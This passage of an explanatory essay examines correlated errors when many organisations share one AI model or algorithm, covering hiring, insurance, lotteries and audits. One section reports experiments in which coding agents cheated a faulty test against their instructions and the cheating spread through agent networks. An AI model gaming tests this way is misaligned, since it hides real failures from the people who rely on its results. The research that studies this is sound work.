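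Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave each of 30 simulated firms one job to fill from 60 applicants. Applicants got the jobs they most wanted when every firm used the same LLM. Sending many applications also helped less. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made someone about twice as likely to find a job, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Employers did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen LLM and best when they used the latest models from several companies, because those models' greater accuracy outweighed their more similar mistakes.

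Peng and Garg's argument depends on the number of places being fixed, which is a reasonable assumption for many jobs and university courses but less so for loans or benefits. A bank that wrongly refuses a good borrower doesn't have to lend to someone else, and a benefits office that wrongly refuses a claim doesn't grant another in its place. In those cases, a shared mistake can increase the number of people who get nothing. Peng and Garg also say their results don't address the danger of a shared algorithm spreading racial or socioeconomic discrimination throughout a market.

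Hedden and Raghavan reach a similar verdict on hiring and add that the source of discrimination is easier to find when all firms use one ranking, because an investigator can trace the results directly to it. When each firm uses its own ranking, the results depend on how the rankings interact and on which firm hires first.

A shared algorithm may stop people from learning about its mistakes. Suppose the first few recruiters who see someone's profile on a hiring website scroll past it. The website may then rank the candidate as weak and stop showing the profile. If all recruiters use that website, nobody will hire the candidate and discover that the ranking was wrong. Recruiters who found people in different ways might have given the candidate another chance. The mistake can therefore go undetected indefinitely, because an auditor would have no record of how the candidate performed on the job.

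### Failures that happen together or spread

Copies of a program can fail together when the same event affects all of them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo explained that its cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. So many cars sent requests at once that some had to wait for a reply. A test with one car at one dark junction would probably have missed the problem, because the worker would have replied promptly.

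Failures can also spread from one AI agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to cheat by writing code designed only to pass that test, but they could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

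Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, all using that model. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the latest code from six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. Vaid made one agent in each network cheat every time and 64 others submit honest code. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

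The 44% and 2% figures don't by themselves prove that agents copied one another, because Vaid didn't control which agents had cheating neighbours once cheating began to spread. But in other experiments, agents became far more likely to cheat when Vaid changed only what the shared record contained. The agents were not deterministic, since copies of the same model with the same instructions sometimes cheated and sometimes didn't. Their errors were correlated because they could see one another's work.

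An error that spreads does more damage than the harm formula predicts, because the formula assumes a constant error rate. In Vaid's networks, the rate nearly tripled within three rounds.

Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still went on to cheat. Warnings worked better. When honest agents in the networks told the others that the test was faulty, cheating reached 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

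These experiments used an artificial task in which honest code could never pass every test, so a teammate's cheat showed agents both how to succeed and that the system would accept cheating. The results also depended on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Even in the networks of GPT-5.6 Luna agents, Vaid found no cheating among 3,055 agents on a second problem.

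### Insurers and central banks

Insurers have a financial reason to care whether errors happen at the same time. A company that sells 10,000 policies, each with a 5% chance of a $100,000 claim per year, expects to pay $50 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will rarely pay more than $55 million. If one fault can trigger all of them, it will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in about one year out of 20. The average cost is the same, but the company needs access to $1 billion to survive the bad year.

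In November 2025, PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* cited a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. WR Berkley wanted to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* links the requests to fear of many related losses at once.

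Insurers' requests to exclude AI from their coverage have since become common. More than 60 insurers filed them in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of requests. CSIS warns that the failure of a single widely used model could cause thousands of losses among unrelated customers, which would make AI more like terrorism or a pandemic than an ordinary business risk.

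Spreading customers across several AI companies may not solve the problem. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even when customers use different providers. This fits Kim's finding that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

The exclusions don't show that insurers consider a catastrophe likely, since CSIS also attributes them to a lack of information. Insurers often can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. CSIS cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but its examples include copyright claims and a suicide, which are separate disputes rather than one failure affecting many companies. *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial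 warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports the insurer's concern that confirmed AI claims understate total losses because other losses fall under cyber, directors' or general liability policies.

Some insurers will cover AI if they can examine it. CSIS reports that Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that the insurer itself evaluated, and that Beazley asks customers how they govern their use of AI before covering them. This gives an outsider a financial reason to look for faults before they cause losses. But the specialist policies pay at most $25–50 million per customer, so they would cover only a small part of a very large failure.

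Central banks have a similar concern about trading. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and react in the same way to a shock, worsening a fall in prices. Lending offers a partial precedent. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who wrote that lenders' increasingly similar methods of assessing credit "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed". That episode shows that financial firms can make the same mistake together, but it didn't involve today's AI models.

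Warnings of the largest disasters rest mostly on models and scenarios. Robodebt and Horizon did great harm, but each involved one organisation's system and much simpler software than an LLM. CrowdStrike's update showed that one supplier's fault can disrupt companies around the world within hours. The Waymo cars in San Francisco failed together, but only in one city and for a short time. Insurers and regulators have only inferred, from how firms share technology, that thousands of businesses' AI systems could collapse at once or that similar trading models could cause a market crash.

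CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, because insurers can't set a sensible price for coverage without knowing how often AI systems fail and how much the failures cost.

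## Can variety or randomness limit shared errors without hindering audits?

Variety and randomness can limit shared errors without making decisions hard to audit, as long as operators keep every program they used and record every random choice. Both methods help much less when the error comes from a gap in everyone's data.

If 20 employers use the same hiring algorithm, an investigator has only one program to examine, which Hedden and Raghavan count as an advantage. But one mistake can hurt an applicant's chances with all 20. If the employers use different programs or leave some decisions to chance, the applicant gets more than one try, though similar applicants then get different answers, which is partly why hiring managers were so hard to investigate.

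### Randomness that an auditor can replay

Human noise is hard to investigate mainly because nobody can rerun it. A judge can't decide a case again in the same mood, or say how likely a harsher sentence was. An auditor who has a program's random seed can replay its decision exactly, and can often find out how likely other decisions were.

Suppose a program chooses borderline applicants for interviews by lottery, and changing an applicant's name cuts the chance of an interview from 50% to 40%. An auditor who sees only the results would need about 385 applications under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the program calculates the chances before the lottery, the auditor can read both numbers directly.

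A recorded seed does not prove that a draw was fair if the operator chose the seed. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll and colleagues, 2017), a law review article, points out that any result a random process could have produced looks legitimate. An official whose friend has a 1% chance of winning could rerun the draw with new seeds until the friend wins, which would take 100 attempts on average, and then record the winning seed. An auditor who replayed the draw with that seed would get the same result and find nothing wrong.

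Kroll and colleagues recommend that the operator first publish a cryptographic commitment, a digital fingerprint that later proves nobody has changed the program or the data. The seed should then come from a source that no interested party controls, such as public dice rolls. The operator can also mix in a number supplied by each applicant.

Outsiders can also check a lottery's results against the pattern that random selection should produce. The United States awards some visas by lottery, and almost 15 million people entered the one for 2012. A new computer program was supposed to shuffle the applications but left them in almost the order they had arrived, according to *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. As a result, 98% of the winning applications came from the first two days of a 30-day entry period.

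No single winner's result would have looked suspicious, but complaints about the dates led the State Department to take the results offline within four days. It cancelled them eight days later. People could see that the draw had failed without knowing who deserved a visa. The correction still hurt the roughly 22,000 people who had already seen that they won. Some sued, and most of the plaintiffs were not selected in the second draw.

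### Lotteries for borderline applicants

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose using chance when organisations rely on uncertain predictions to allocate scarce goods. In their partial lottery, the strongest applicants get places outright, the weakest get none, and those near the cutoff enter a draw that gives higher scorers better odds.

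Suppose three employers receive the same 200 applications, score them with the same program and can each interview 50 people. If each interviews its top 50, they all choose the same people, and the other 150 get no interview. Now suppose each employer interviews the top 25 and draws the other 25 at random from the next 50 applicants, with equal odds for simplicity. Each applicant in the draw has a 0.5³, or one in eight, chance of missing out all three times. About 44 of the 50 will get at least one interview, and the number of applicants who get none falls from 150 to about 131. This only works if the employers use different random seeds, since with the same seed the same people would lose all three draws.

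Randomising selection means that some places go to weaker candidates. In one of Jain and colleagues' simulations, a partial lottery lowered the share of places that went to suitable people by about 2 percentage points. But when there were more than two organisations, the rate at which people were rejected everywhere fell by more than 20%.

They also measured how much a lottery reduces accuracy, using Swiss unemployment records from 2003. The aim was to direct help to people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Of the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, 63.3% were out of work that long, compared with 44% of the whole group. Awarding half of the places by lottery near the cutoff lowered the share of correct choices by only 0.8 percentage points, because the predictions barely distinguished between people there.

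Another version of the lottery applies only where a program's answer is most arbitrary. The researchers trained 11 models on different samples of the data, gave places to everyone all 11 selected, and drew lots for the remaining places among people only some selected. With one type of model, the draw decided 32% of the places, and the success rate fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

A lottery treats equal cases unequally, which is much of what people dislike about noisy judges. Jain and colleagues answer this objection with an argument from the philosopher John Broome. When several people have equally good claims to something that can't be divided, some of them must lose, and an equal chance comes closest to satisfying them all. Broome thought people with slightly weaker claims should have a chance too.

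Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, replied that a weighted lottery could give a medicine to someone who would otherwise lose a finger and deny it to someone who would die. Limiting the lottery to borderline cases avoids the worst of these results. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that unequal claims call for a lottery, since fairness may just mean choosing the people with the strongest claims. They argue that even if two applicants ideally deserved chances of 90% and 10%, giving the place to the stronger one would be closer to that ideal than tossing a coin. They also note that an interview often has little value for someone who doesn't get the job, and a lottery for interviews doesn't create more jobs.

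Broome's argument depends on scarcity. A claimant who meets the legal conditions for a benefit is entitled to it, so a lottery would wrong the losers. Jain and colleagues rule out lotteries in criminal justice for a similar reason, because courts must judge each defendant separately. They also don't accept human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery, since prejudice can concentrate the bad outcomes on the same groups.

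Some schools, medical schools and providers of scarce COVID-19 treatments have used lotteries. But the evidence for combining a lottery with a predictive algorithm comes from simulations and old records, not from an organisation that has tried it.

### Combining different models

Using several models helps only if they fail on different questions and are about equally good. Chen found that a vote among models of unequal quality usually did worse than the best one alone, so he also compared models of similar quality, choosing six that scored between 74% and 86.5% on a hard multiple-choice test. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from the best model. At those correlations, three answers from different models are worth about 1.6 independent answers, and three from the same model are worth about 1.2.

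With three answers on each side, the mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. Chen repeated the comparison with 60 different divisions of the data, and the mixed group was more accurate every time, by 1 to 5 points. On a mathematics test where the models' errors were more alike (a correlation of 0.59), the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance. He cautions that the main result comes from one set of similar models, and that another way of combining the answers gave a smaller gain that could also have been due to chance. The experiment used benchmark questions, so it doesn't show how much a mixed group would help with real decisions.

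A group of models can be as easy to audit as one. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many algorithms into one, for instance by averaging the scores they give each candidate. Employers would then share one ranking that an investigator could trace, and some of the algorithms' quirks would cancel out. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that such a combination can perform at least as well as separate algorithms, but they aren't sure it is practical. Competing employers would have to agree to pool their algorithms, and any error that most of the algorithms shared would still affect every applicant.

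### Different models from the same data

Companies often have to train their models on the same data. Cohen and colleagues' *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether they can do this without all failing the same people. Training usually involves random choices, so different random seeds can produce different models. Whether this reduces shared failures depends on where the error comes from.

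Let *q* be the chance that one trained model is wrong about a particular person, allowing for luck in both the data and the seed. Let *ρ* limit the effect of luck in the data: if two models use the same seed but separate samples from the same population, they disagree about that person with probability at most *ρ*. Cohen and colleagues proved that if *q* is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √*ρ* the data will be good enough that

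chance that *k* models with fresh seeds are all wrong ≤ (2*q* + √*ρ*)ᵏ

If *q* is 5% and *ρ* is 0.01, the chance that five models all fail the person is at most 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the five companies shared one model, the chance would be 5%. The guarantee covers at least 90% of the data sets the companies might have drawn.

Stable training produces useful variety. If a given seed leads to the same answer on almost any data, the mistakes must come mostly from the seed, so a new seed may avoid them. The condition on *q* matters because a method that is usually wrong about someone will stay wrong under most seeds.

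But this requires a lot of data, and the amount grows roughly with 1/*ρ*². Cohen and colleagues conclude that the companies would usually do better to collect more data and train each model on a separate part, unless they need this stability for other reasons. Five models trained on independent samples would all fail the person with probability *q*⁵, or about one in three million.

Changing the random seed doesn't supply missing information, so every model may still reject a small group that the shared data leaves out. If the group makes up one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of missing it entirely. That chance falls to 5% with 3,000 people and 1% with 4,600. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid the need for extra data.

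Companies that adapt the same pretrained model also risk all making a mistake about the same person. Suppose half of the possible pretrained models would always lead to a mistake about someone and the other half never would. The chance that five companies all fail that person is one in two if they share a model chosen at random, but one in 32 if each independently chooses its own at random.

All these results are mathematical. They cover yes-or-no decisions with a fixed correct answer, and nobody has yet tested them on real lenders or employers.

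### Releasing a program in stages

An operator can limit the harm from a new fault by first using an updated program for only a small share of cases. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to a random 1% of customers' computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a day, and a new version of its program wrongly refuses 5% of the claims it handles. Over the first ten days, specialists check 100 of the new version's decisions, chosen at random, against payslips. The chance that they miss the fault is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Suppose they find it at the end of day ten and the office takes another 60 days to withdraw the program.

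| Wrong refusals | Used for every claim | Used for 1% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| During the ten days of checking | 5,000 | 50 |
| During the next 60 days | 30,000 | 300 |
| Total | 35,000 | 350 |

The staged release works here because the specialists' checks don't depend on the number of victims. If the office relied on complaints instead, and one in 1,000 wrongly refused claimants persuaded an official to investigate, the 50 refusals in the first ten days would have a 5% chance of triggering an investigation. The office would probably see no problem and start using the program for everyone.

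Waymo's experience suggests that a gradual release offers little protection without a suitable check. The company began releasing the software that made its cars pass school buses weeks before putting it on most of its fleet, but its monitoring detected no incident until after the wider release.

Software companies commonly release updates in stages, but small trials will miss some faults. An error that affects one claim in 10,000 probably won't occur among the 1,000 claims in the example. Other faults, such as Waymo's queue for remote assistance during the San Francisco power cut, appear only at scale. Staging also makes most people wait for the improvement when the new version is better.

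### Random checks by people

Specialists who check a random sample against reliable evidence can find errors that every copy of a program shares. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose that government agencies set aside a random group of cases for people to decide without the algorithm. Comparing the results would expose errors that the program makes but the staff don't. It would have missed much of the problem in Michigan, where employees averaged people's wages just as the program did, so the checkers also need evidence such as weekly pay records.

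Election officials already use random checks of this kind. A scanner that misreads a certain mark will misread it again in a machine recount, so auditors examine randomly chosen paper ballots by hand. According to *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018), Colorado selects the ballots with a seed from 20 public rolls of ten-sided dice, and anyone who knows the seed can verify the selection. Officials should fix the order of the ballots before rolling the dice, because someone who already knew the seed might be able to order the ballots so that the selected ones support a false result.

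*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) applies the same principle to private records. An organisation commits to its list of cases before a public random number is generated, and that number then determines which cases the auditor sees.

Auditors also need to know what to do when they find an error. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009), which describes four pilot audits, explains that older methods calculated how many ballots to check but not whether it was safe to stop after finding a discrepancy. A risk-limiting audit ensures a large chance of a full hand count whenever the announced outcome is wrong. A benefits office could commit to suspending its program if a random check found more than a set number of errors. Without such a commitment, an operator can keep running a program despite the errors others find,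 as the department running Robodebt did.
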